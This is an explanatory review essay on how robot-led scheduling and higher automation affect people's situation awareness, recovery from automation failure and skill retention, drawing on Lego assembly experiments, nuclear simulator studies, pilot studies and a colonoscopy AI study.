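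*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between how much people know about their situation and how well they perform across many tasks. Some of that association may exist because skilled people are better at both. This association makes it reasonable to predict that the robot-led students would recover poorly, but nobody has tested that on them, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a larger group.

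### People who want the robot to lead

If robot scheduling does reduce awareness, people may accept the loss willingly. In the 2015 experiment, 24 participants each tried all three arrangements. They were most willing to work with the robot again when it allocated all the jobs, and least willing when they had to allocate them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to prefer sharing the decisions.

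The team was also much faster when the robot allocated the jobs. Average planning and assembly times totaled 550 seconds when the robot made the decisions, 672 seconds when the robot and participant shared them, and 897 seconds when the participant made them all. Most of the time saved was planning time. The participants were allocating jobs for the first time, and practice would probably have narrowed the gap.

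Their comments help to explain the preference. One found planning for three teammates "a headache". Another disliked the idea of "taking the thinking away from the workers". In a version where a person played the robot's part, one participant wanted to allocate the jobs "to be able to see the big picture". This was a minority view, although the 2017 questionnaire went on to measure almost exactly this ability to see the big picture.

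These preferences came from students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session in which the robot's schedule never failed. The participants experienced how much work planning took and how fast the robot was, but they never needed information they lacked, so they had no reason to count that lack against the robot. A factory that let its workers choose an arrangement after a smooth trial run would rely on the same incomplete experience.

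In *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a robot arm to grind simulated damage off a surface. They felt much less autonomy when the robot guided the tool's position than when it supplied only the pressure. Yet they gave the second-highest acceptance rating to the arrangement in which the robot did both while they watched for mistakes. The experiment measured autonomy, engagement and workload but did not test what people knew, so it cannot show whether the arrangements they liked kept them informed.

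### A robot that plans and a program that interrupts

*Plan or not* (Zhang and colleagues, 2014) studied a robot that planned its own work and let a person overrule it, whereas the robot in the Lego experiments planned other people's work. Nineteen students each worked with a simulated humanoid robot in an office building after a disaster. Each pair had 20 minutes to report the number of casualties in as many rooms as possible. The students saw the building only through the robot's cameras and had to solve spatial puzzles at the same time.

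Both versions of the robot listed the actions they could take next. The planning version also highlighted the action it had chosen and carried it out after ten seconds unless the student picked another. The version without a planner waited for an instruction. One minute into the task, the students learned which doors might be blocked. The robot did not have this information, so the students had a reason to monitor its plan.

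Students with the planning robot did better on both the search and the puzzles. Over time they let more of its choices go through, then became more active again near the end. The researchers had predicted that these students would be less aware of what the robot was doing, but found no significant difference.

This is weak evidence that awareness was unharmed. The study measured awareness with three self-ratings about the robot's position and actions, which have the usual problems of self-ratings. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.67, which would mean that the groups hardly differed, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. With 19 people, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold could easily be real.

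Zhang and colleagues suggest that the highlighted action may have kept people informed by showing them what the robot was about to do. This is plausible, and participants in the Lego room had no such display; they studied the schedule once and then received their own instructions. But students using the robot without a planner also always knew what it would do next, because it did nothing until they chose an action. Testing the suggestion would require a planning robot that hid its choice, which the study did not include.

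A program can also lead by deciding what a person should attend to. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Gao, Cummings and Solovey, 2014), 24 pairs of people supervised 24 simulated search-and-rescue robots. When a victim appeared on a robot's camera, someone had to notice the victim and mark the position on a map. Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions. In one, the program didn't prompt them to switch robots. In another, it suggested switching, with a message and a beep, after a person had spent 30 seconds on the same robot. In the third, it gave the same warning and, five seconds later, switched the person to another robot chosen at random.

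In half of the pairs, each person had 12 robots of their own. When the program did not intervene, these people took an average of 103.2 seconds to mark a victim after the victim came into view. They took 88.0 seconds when the program made suggestions and 128.6 seconds when it forced them to switch. The other pairs shared all 24 robots, and the program made no significant difference to their times, perhaps because one person could deal with a victim while the other was busy. The number of victims found did not change significantly with the program's behaviour in either kind of pair.

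Gao and colleagues think that forced switching may have slowed people down because it interrupted them and they had to regain situation awareness, but they did not measure awareness. A simpler explanation is that the program chose the next robot at random, so it could pull someone away from a robot that had just found a victim and give them one facing an empty corridor. Forced switching might not have slowed people down if the program had chosen well. The experiment does show that advice that helps as a suggestion can hurt performance when people are forced to follow it, at least when the adviser has less information than the person does.

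There is even less evidence about teams led by AI agents. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) extends Endsley's account of team awareness to agents whose course of action is open-ended, but it is theoretical. The maze games described earlier put language models in charge of who moved but did not test what the players knew. Such a test would need some new questions. The Lego researchers could ask people who would do each remaining job and mark their answers as right or wrong because the robot had fixed the schedule in advance. If an agent works out its plan as it goes, there may be no correct answer to compare with a person's prediction, so it may be more useful to ask what the agent is trying to achieve and what would make it change course.

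### How much does a teammate need to know?

The Lego error score treats every fact as equally important, which the researchers state as an assumption. Forgetting which kit the robot is fetching counts as much as forgetting one's own job. Senaratne, Tian and colleagues argue against this kind of standard in *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (*ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction*, 2025). They say people in a team with robots do not need to know everything at all times, because what they need to know depends on their role, the task and the conditions, all of which change. They base this on interviews with people who regularly work with robots. The interviewees' fields included disaster response, mine inspection, surgery and farming, according to *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams*, a summary from CSIRO, the Australian science agency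 where most of these researchers work.

Interviews can show what experienced people think they need, but not whether they are right. Still, the argument reveals a gap in the 2017 experiment. A student who was building one kit while the robot fetched another had little use for a full list of what everyone had done. Not knowing it may have been a sensible way to save attention, just as skipping a check can be sensible when a machine rarely fails. To show that people knew too little when the robot allocated tasks, the researchers would have had to establish what each person needed to know and show that they did not know it.

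But if the robot had failed, the student would have needed to know within seconds which kits it had already inspected, what the assistant was doing, and how much of each ten-minute limit was left, so that they could reorganise the work. They could have found out some of this by looking around the room or asking the assistant. But they couldn't have seen how much time was left, because a half-built Lego kit doesn't show when somebody started to fetch it.

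## How the degree of automation affects recovery from failure

The students in the Lego experiment never had to manage without the robot. Other researchers have tested many times, usually in a simulator, how people manage when automation fails. A computer does part of a job for a while, then stops, and the person has to carry on. Researchers vary how much the computer does before it stops to find out whether people cope worse with losing a machine that did more.

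### Three experiments that took the machine away

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris reported an experiment in which people chose routes for car journeys under five levels of automation. At the lowest level, people chose without help. At the next three, an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, offered recommendations, acted if the person consented, or acted unless the person vetoed its choice. At the highest, the system decided alone. The system then failed, and everyone had to choose routes without it.

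People were slower to decide after the failure in the conditions where their situation awareness had been low, and awareness was lowest under full automation. People under full automation had noticed much the same facts as those who chose their own routes, but they understood less about what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing, in which people receive a decision without having to combine the facts themselves.

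The measured delay covers only part of a real recovery. In slides from 2000, Endsley separates detecting that a system has failed from working out what state it is in. Detection is easy when recommendations stop appearing.

Endsley and Kaber (1999) used a faster task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people watched targets move towards the centre of a screen and had to clear each one before it reached the centre or hit another target. A computer could share or take over four functions: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Different combinations gave ten levels, from manual control to full automation. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well people recovered.

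Automating the last function, carrying out the choice, helped most while the computer worked but harmed recovery when it failed. Letting the computer select the option improved performance only slightly, but it reduced people's workload and improved their awareness. The improved awareness is hard to reconcile with the route experiment, where people who gave up the choice understood less. The pace of the task may explain the difference. People who no longer have to pick the next target in a hurry have more time to look at the rest of the screen, whereas people choosing a route are probably less rushed.

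The experiment had ten levels of automation, and whenever the computer alone chose an action, it also carried it out. The experiment therefore did not test the arrangement in a robot-led warehouse, where a robot assigns jobs and people do them. The results still suggest a risk there, because the harm from high automation was worse when the system queued tasks in advance, as a robot does when it schedules people's work.

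Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, used the same kind of task and added a gauge that people had to watch. They also made the automation adaptive, so control of the main task passed back and forth between person and computer. The level of automation determined how well people did the main task and how aware they were of what was happening in it. The share of time the computer was in control determined how busy they felt and how well they watched the gauge. Low levels of automation gave the best performance, while intermediate levels gave the best awareness.

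A later meta-analysis scored the relation between degree of automation and recovery in this experiment as zero. One possible reason is that control regularly returned to people, so they stayed in practice and knew to expect it. People working with a robot that breaks down once a year would not get this practice or learn to expect a handover.

### The lumberjack effect

Experiments of this size can easily disagree by chance, so it helps to pool them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues did this in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. They were testing the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but leaves people worse off when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), they describe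 this expected pattern with the saying "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the analysts could not average them in the usual way. For each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. Let *N* be the number of pairs of conditions. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which the more automated condition scored higher, *D* the number in which it scored lower, and *T* the number of ties. Then:

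τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N*(*N* − *T*))

Suppose an experiment has five conditions, which make ten pairs. People recover best after manual control and worst after full automation, and the three conditions in between do not differ significantly. Three pairs are tied, and in each of the other seven, recovery is worse after the more automated condition, so τ is −7/√70, or −0.84. The route experiment has the same recovery score in the meta-analysis.

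The averages across experiments were:

| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Recovery performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

As predicted, more automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but worsen recovery from failure and situation awareness. The evidence is strongest for the benefit to routine performance. For recovery, five of the nine experiments had negative scores, three scored about zero and one had a mildly positive score. For awareness, five of the eleven had negative scores, four scored zero and two, both by Endsley and Kaber, had positive scores. The pattern was most extreme in an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm. It had the maximum scores for improved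 routine performance, reduced workload and lost awareness.

These figures do not measure how much worse people recover. In an experiment with only two conditions, any significant difference scores +1 or −1, whether people took half a second longer or half a minute. The analysts also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have given p-values of about 0.06 for recovery and 0.10 for awareness, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a trade-off is therefore reasonable for recovery but rather weak for awareness.

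The analysts also counted some mistakes, such as following a computer's wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. A badly handled failure could therefore count as poor awareness, which makes it harder to tell whether poor awareness causes people to handle failures badly.

A designer may still be right to choose more automation even if the trade-off is real. In the 2015 Lego experiment, teams finished an average of 347 seconds sooner when the robot assigned the jobs than when a person did. Suppose each robot failure delayed the team by an hour because nobody knew what was going on. The robot would still save time overall if it failed in fewer than about one session in eleven. The calculation is very different if a failure can kill someone, as it can in a cockpit.

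The analysts concluded that each increase in automation, even from a low level, seems to raise the risk of poor recovery. Their data don't support a claim this strong, because rankings can show that recovery tends to get worse as automation increases, but not whether it declines gradually or stays level and then drops. If it stays level at first, designers could automate up to the drop without making recovery worse.

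### From informing to choosing

The meta-analysis also suggested that such a drop might occur where automation goes from only giving people information to also recommending or choosing what to do. In the six experiments that compared these two conditions, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The analysts looked at other features that might explain why the trade-off was strong in some experiments and absent in others, but the number of tasks people had to do at once, the type of display and whether the participants were experts made no apparent difference.

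The analysts explained this with the generation effect. They argued that people who choose their own actions keep a better picture of the situation, which helps them when the machine fails. The analysts recommended that people keep some part in deciding and acting where recovery matters.

This boundary is a plausible hypothesis with a small amount of support, and the figure of −0.90 makes it look better established than it is. According to the meta-analysis's own scores for each experiment, only two of the six experiments measured recovery after a complete breakdown. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran both, and Onnasch and Manzey also worked on the meta-analysis. One of the two experiments found no effect on awareness, although lost awareness was supposed to explain poor recovery. The analysts also found the boundary after seeing the data, while checking several possible explanations.

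The target-clearing experiment fits it poorly, because recovery there suffered when people stopped acting, and having the computer choose helped awareness. Its score for recovery was almost exactly zero, but this may hide a real effect, because a ranking from manual control to full automation mixes levels that differ in who chooses with levels that differ in who acts, and the two effects can cancel out.

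A robot that assigns tasks is clearly past the proposed boundary, because it chooses the assembler's next pump instead of telling her which pumps are waiting and letting her pick. It also goes further than a program that only recommends, since she may have no way to refuse. Even the Lego group that allocated the jobs was partly past the boundary, because the robot set the order.

It is harder to determine how far past the boundary such a robot falls. The meta-analysis could rank two machines by degree of automation only when one did at least as much as the other at every stage. It therefore cannot rank a scheduling robot, which mostly decides, against an autopilot, which mostly acts.

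When a scheduling robot fails, its human teammates have to take over the scheduling, which is the part of the job they had stopped doing. Because they still do the physical work, they should be fairly safe if losing that work is what damages recovery, but it doesn't give them practice at scheduling. They could still fit gaskets, for example, but might fit them in the wrong pumps.

### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

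Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators of nuclear plants, doubted that the results would apply to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they tested the lumberjack effect with data from an earlier experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway.

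Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. A computerised system helped them through their operating procedures, and each crew used it at all four of its settings, from manual to highly automated. A program that takes people through a procedure influences what they do next, so this system is closer to a leading machine than most of the automation in the laboratory studies.

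In a 2024 rejoinder to their critics, Skraaning and Jamieson describe the task in more detail. The crew began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, opening and closing 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open, which the crew was supposed to shut off with a block valve. A disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, then brought the relief system into use. If the crew did not close the block valve quickly, the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall too fast. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the fault again.

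More automation did not significantly affect how fast or how well the crews dealt with the valve, or their workload. Their situation awareness scores rose as automation increased, contrary to the lumberjack prediction, and the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in the scores. But the operators reported more difficulty working with the system and felt more out of the loop when there was more automation.

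In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe three other simulator studies that added to their doubts. In a 2002 study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. The test statistics imply that the study had only six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone. A 2009 study looked for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop while automation took a plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers identified 17 probable cases, but after experts examined them, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

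The remaining study, from 1998, raises doubt about the idea of a degree of automation. Experts had sorted six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this classification against records of what the plant's automatic devices did, such as how often each device acted and for how long. They could get almost any classification of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used. A theory that predicts performance from the degree of automation is not much use in a control room if nobody can tell which of two shifts was more automated.

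### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the 2019 paper. The most serious is that the failure occurred in a plant valve, while the procedure system kept working and was available to help. They argue that a more capable assistant that keeps working might well improve the handling of a fault, and that this would not contradict the lumberjack effect. Testing the effect would have required the procedure system to become unavailable or suggest a wrong step.

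This objection is largely right, but it overlooks that the automation could not continue to the next step when the valve stuck. The crew did have to work without its help, although the automation had stopped for a good reason. Skraaning and Jamieson also argue that real automation often fails in complicated ways, for example when a faulty sensor gives it wrong data, while experiments tend to use a few simple failures. Only two of the driving studies in a review they cite involved a systemic failure of this kind.

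A robot-led team could face a problem similar to the stuck valve if a jammed conveyor halted the robot's schedule. The crews' results are mildly reassuring about that kind of failure, but they provide much less evidence about what would happen if the robot lost its schedule or sent people to the wrong shelves all morning.

Another objection concerns the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that nobody has adequately validated any measure of awareness for process control, and that experienced operators keep a running memory of events. Even so, someone with good general knowledge of the plant could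 score well after losing track of what was happening. The rise in scores is therefore weak evidence that automation improved awareness.

Wickens and colleagues also object that the 2019 paper discounted the operators' reports of being out of the loop. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the operators may have just disliked an unfamiliar system. Neither explanation can be ruled out, and self-ratings were a poor guide to what people knew in the Lego experiment too.

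With only eight crews, the study could easily have missed a real effect on performance. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall*, responded by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series. They still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and estimated the new analysis's statistical power at 0.94. Power depends on the effect size assumed, so they could still have missed a small effect. But the new analysis addresses the concern about sample size better than the original paper did, and it makes a large effect on how crews handled the valve unlikely.

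The last objection, that the experiment did not measure routine performance, still applies. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Without that measure, nobody can tell whether the automation brought a gain without the expected loss, or brought no gain, in which case the effect would not predict a loss.

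### Professionals and students

Jamieson and Skraaning list six studies that used professionals or realistic simulators, including two of their own. None of the scores they list shows that more automation worsened situation awareness or recovery from failure. But some of the studies were very small, including one with six participants and another with three in each condition.

The list also leaves out some contrary evidence. For an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which airline pilots used a decision aid for in-flight icing, it records only that the aid improved routine performance. The 2014 meta-analysis cites the same experiment as an example of better routine performance and worse performance when automation fails. Neither work gives the experiment a recovery score, apparently because the aid gave wrong advice instead of breaking down completely. So at least one study of professionals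 in a realistic simulator found the trade-off when the automation gave wrong advice, the kind of failure that the nuclear experiment lacked.

There is still good reason to expect professionals to do better than students. Skraaning and Jamieson quote the psychologist Shayne Loft, who points out that most experiments present failures at random, so participants cannot learn when to expect them. In aviation and defence, Loft has seen people learn the conditions in which a machine performs poorly and predict when they will have to step in. A warehouse worker might similarly learn that a robot's plans go wrong whenever a delivery is late. This would be harder if the robot's software changed every few weeks.

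In the nuclear experiment, professionals handled a plant fault well while their automation worked correctly. The laboratory experiments mostly tested students who had just learned a task and then lost the automation. Because the participants, tasks and failures all differed, comparing the experiments cannot show which difference explains the results. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that designers cannot predict how well a professional team will recover from the degree of automation alone, but their data do not justify telling designers that recovery is not at risk.

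The same ambiguity affects a study of railway signalling. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. These results are encouraging for automation that keeps working during train disruptions, but such disruptions are not failures of the automation itself.

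### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent meta-analyses have mostly addressed related questions. Johnson (2025) pooled studies of adaptive automation published between 2000 and 2025 and found that it reliably reduced workload. This result supports the less controversial part of the lumberjack effect and agrees with Kaber and Endsley's finding that people feel less busy when the computer is in control more of the time.

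Driving is now where people most often encounter automation that leaves them responsible. Research on it is no more consistent than it was in 2014. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) note that some earlier studies found the same workload with partial automation as with manual driving, while others found a less suitable level. Studies also disagreed about whether drivers look away from the road more. These studies measured what drivers do while the automation works, which is only indirect evidence of how they recover when it fails.

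The 2026 meta-analysis *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* gives some support to the sceptics. Of the seven factors it examined, type of task had the strongest association with awareness. If that holds for teams led by machines, results from clearing targets or running a reactor will be a poor guide to how warehouse teams recover from failure, and researchers will have to test that by switching off the robot in a warehouse.

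## How trained people lose skills that a machine now exercises for them

Most participants in the laboratory experiments on automation failure had just learned the task, so they had no long-standing skill to lose. A pilot or a doctor may work with a machine for years before having to manage without it, which is long enough for skills to decay.

### What fades and what lasts

Psychologists first studied how people forget skills by experimenting on themselves. In 1913 a group of researchers described learning to type through five months of daily practice. One of them retook the typing test after 25 years without practice, and again after 50 years, when over 80 years old. Tatel (2023) reviews this and similar work in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. People usually performed worse after a break than before it, but they relearned the skill faster than they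 had first learned it. Quick relearning helps if an employer withdraws a machine with a few weeks' notice, but not much if the machine fails in the middle of a job.

The best-known estimate of how fast skills fade comes from a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which pooled 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reports that they found almost no loss within a day of training and a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after a year or more without practice. A loss that large would put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training. But the estimate for long gaps rests on very little data, since half of the results came from gaps of a week or less and only 2% from gaps of more than a year.

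Tatel's own analysis, published as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), includes many more long gaps in practice. It covers skills that involve movement and draws on 457 sources. For each month without practice, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations, or nearly one standard deviation in a year, and speed fell by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. So someone returning to a neglected task may still be fairly quick but make more mistakes. The difference between accuracy and speed is hard to interpret, however, because people can choose to work faster and less accurately.

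Skill loss also depends on the type of task. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, found greater decay in tasks that demanded more thought. Decay was also greater in tasks made up of separate steps with a definite end, such as a start-up procedure, than in continuous tasks such as steering.

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found the same contrast within a single job. They trained people to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months, and tested them again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that people who had learned the hand-eye skills of scanning the instruments and moving the controls well kept most of them. But their ability to remember procedures, keep track of completed steps and recognise abnormal situations had declined considerably.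 Casner told Inside Science, a science news service, that hand-eye skills tend to last once people learn them well.

Psychologists have two main explanations for this kind of forgetting. One is that the memory of the right movement weakens with time. The other is that skills learned later interfere with the earlier one. Both could apply to someone who works with a machine, since that person stops practising the old way of doing the job and practises a new way every day.

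These studies mostly measured what happens when people stop practicing altogether, but people who work with automation usually still get some practice. Airline pilots can switch off the autopilot on a clear day, and they are supposed to check the flight computer's calculations while it is on. Their skills should therefore fade more slowly than the meta-analyses suggest, and how much more slowly depends on how much of this practice they actually do.

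### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

For the doctoral thesis *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009), which led to a journal article in 2010, Ebbatson tested 66 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator. They flew with one engine shut down and without the autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Each pilot followed a radio beam towards the runway in a crosswind, found the cloud too low to land, and climbed away.

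All the pilots had just passed a licence check. Examiners rated the flying of 78% as desirable and the other 22% as tolerable but weaker. When Ebbatson asked the pilots whether working with automation had affected their flying, 77% said their skills had deteriorated.

Ebbatson concludes that recent practice influences pilots' performance more than long-term experience does. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month (the average was three) held their airspeed more steadily on the way down (*r* = −0.44 between practice and variation in speed). Total flying hours had no significant relation to any measure of performance. Career hours in less automated aircraft were related to how pilots moved the controls, but not to how closely the aircraft kept to its speed and path.

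Ebbatson's thesis makes this conclusion look firmer than it is. Of 74 measures of each flight, 12 correlated significantly with recent practice and six with long-term experience. The printed p-values imply one-tailed tests for recent practice and stricter two-tailed tests for long-term experience. With two-tailed tests for both, recent practice would correlate significantly with only five measures, against six for long-term experience. The airspeed result would remain significant, and it is the most important one, because poor control of airspeed has contributed to many accidents.

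It is also unclear whether practice made these pilots better. They had some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who were already good at flying by hand may have done so more often.

*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly avoided this problem by comparing short-haul and long-haul fleets. Haslbeck and Hoermann randomly selected 126 captains and first officers from these fleets and had them fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so they get little practice at landing however much they enjoy it. These crews kept to the approach path less accurately than short-haul crews, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school. *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), an earlier study of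 57 Airbus pilots, also found that practice and training made a significant difference.

Airlines do not assign pilots to fleets at random, so long-haul crews may differ in other ways. They also make fewer flights and use a lot of automation, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The comparison is good evidence that hand-flying gets worse without practice, but weaker evidence about how much of that loss is due to the autopilot.

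### Controlling the aircraft and keeping track of it

Casner and colleagues tested both kinds of skill in the same 16 pilots, who flew Boeing 747-400s professionally and averaged nearly 18,000 hours of experience. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

Most of the pilots could still fly without automation. On the way into an unfamiliar airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 15% of the time without automation and 8% of the time with full automation. They strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% and 2% of the time, respectively. Neither difference was significant. When they had to break off the approach and climb away, they controlled their speed worst with partial automation. They missed 38% of speed assignments when they steered by hand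 with the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 6% when they did everything themselves. This seems to reflect trouble combining their own actions with the machine's more than a loss of manual skill.

Navigation was another matter. The researchers took away the flight computer and its moving map, and the pilots had to find their way using radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this and none still practised it. They could operate the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it. The mistakes came when they had to work out where they were and what should happen next:

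| Navigation task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to break off the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the published heading after breaking off | 6 of 16 |

Four pilots also failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Only one pilot completed the exercise without making any of these errors.

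Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument faults and gave the pilots faulty instruments. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but fewer identified the fault or avoided its consequences. When one altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning. Half of them triggered it at least four times, and one did so 13 times. The same type of fault preceded the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

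Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (*r* = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots stop following the flight when the computer navigates, and so lose the skill, while others keep it by following along. But a pilot who daydreams a lot may perform worse that day without having lost any skill. Failing to start a descent that one has just read aloud also looks like losing track of the flight, which can happen to a pilot whose skills are intact.

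Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Three of the 16 did not recall much early training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings. Those who said they practised this at least sometimes in their airline's refresher courses did no better than the rest, which would be surprising if lack of practice were the problem. Casner and colleagues think the courses may cover only a few familiar failures.

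In the experiment, the copilot had orders not to point out participants' mistakes. In a real cockpit, a colleague might have caught several of them.

Casner and colleagues found hand-flying skills mostly intact, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann write of "erosion." Much of this apparent disagreement probably comes from differences in how skill was measured. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A pilot whose speed wandered by eight knots would have scored perfectly with them but poorly with Ebbatson, who measured moment-to-moment variation in speed. Casner and colleagues also tested only 16 pilots, so they could have missed a difference that shows up among 126. All of these results are consistent with hand-flying that becomes rougher without practice but usually stays within safe limits.

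Manual and cognitive skills are also less distinct than the contrast suggests. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that when they fly by hand, they rely on a mental model of how the aircraft will respond, which lets them act early and with little effort. The experienced plant operators Bainbridge described worked in much the same way.

Even so, the contrast matters for people led by a machine, who keep up their physical skills but get little practice at planning. Planning a team's work is more like navigating than holding an airspeed, because it depends on knowing what the team has done and what has to come next. If the pilots are a guide, planning skills fade faster than physical ones.

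### Polish doctors and an AI that finds growths

Until recently, nearly all the evidence on skill decay and automation came from pilots. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study of hospital doctors, examined how well endoscopists found growths in the bowel without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves, which directs where the doctor looks but leaves the decisions to the doctor.

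Four Polish centres began using the AI at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial, with the system on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced the AI with those done on AI-free days in the three months afterwards. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre so that the doctors could get used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

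Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and detection fell at all four centres.

This matters for patients because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, was the same in both periods, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to be reassuring, but there is no sign in them that the doctors had begun to miss the most serious growths.

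### Was it a loss of skill?

The trial randomized which days had AI, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after AI was introduced. At about the time of its introduction, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with and without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find because of differences other than age and sex. The doctors may also have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking.

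In colonoscopies done with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with the 28.4% they had found without help. The difference was not significant after adjustment, but an increase was expected, since an earlier meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload may have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off.

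Many trials have compared doctors using AI with the same doctors working without it. Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from the same three figures that if using AI makes doctors worse on the days without it, those trials have exaggerated how much it helps. In the Polish centres, AI seemed to add about 3 points compared with AI-free days in the same months, and nothing compared with the months before.

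If the doctors really did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely cause. They still did about four-fifths as many colonoscopies without AI as in the earlier period, not counting the procedures the researchers left out. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay*, people lose half their accuracy at a skill after six and a half months with no practice. Three months of slightly less practice should have had almost no effect on doctors with decades of experience.

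A change of habit would fit better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was also used to detect growths. A doctor who has learned to wait for the AI's marker might keep searching less actively when working without AI. This would be closer to one skill interfering with another than to a memory fading, and a reminder might reverse it much faster than retraining would. Nobody tracked the Polish doctors' eyes, so this explanation is a guess.

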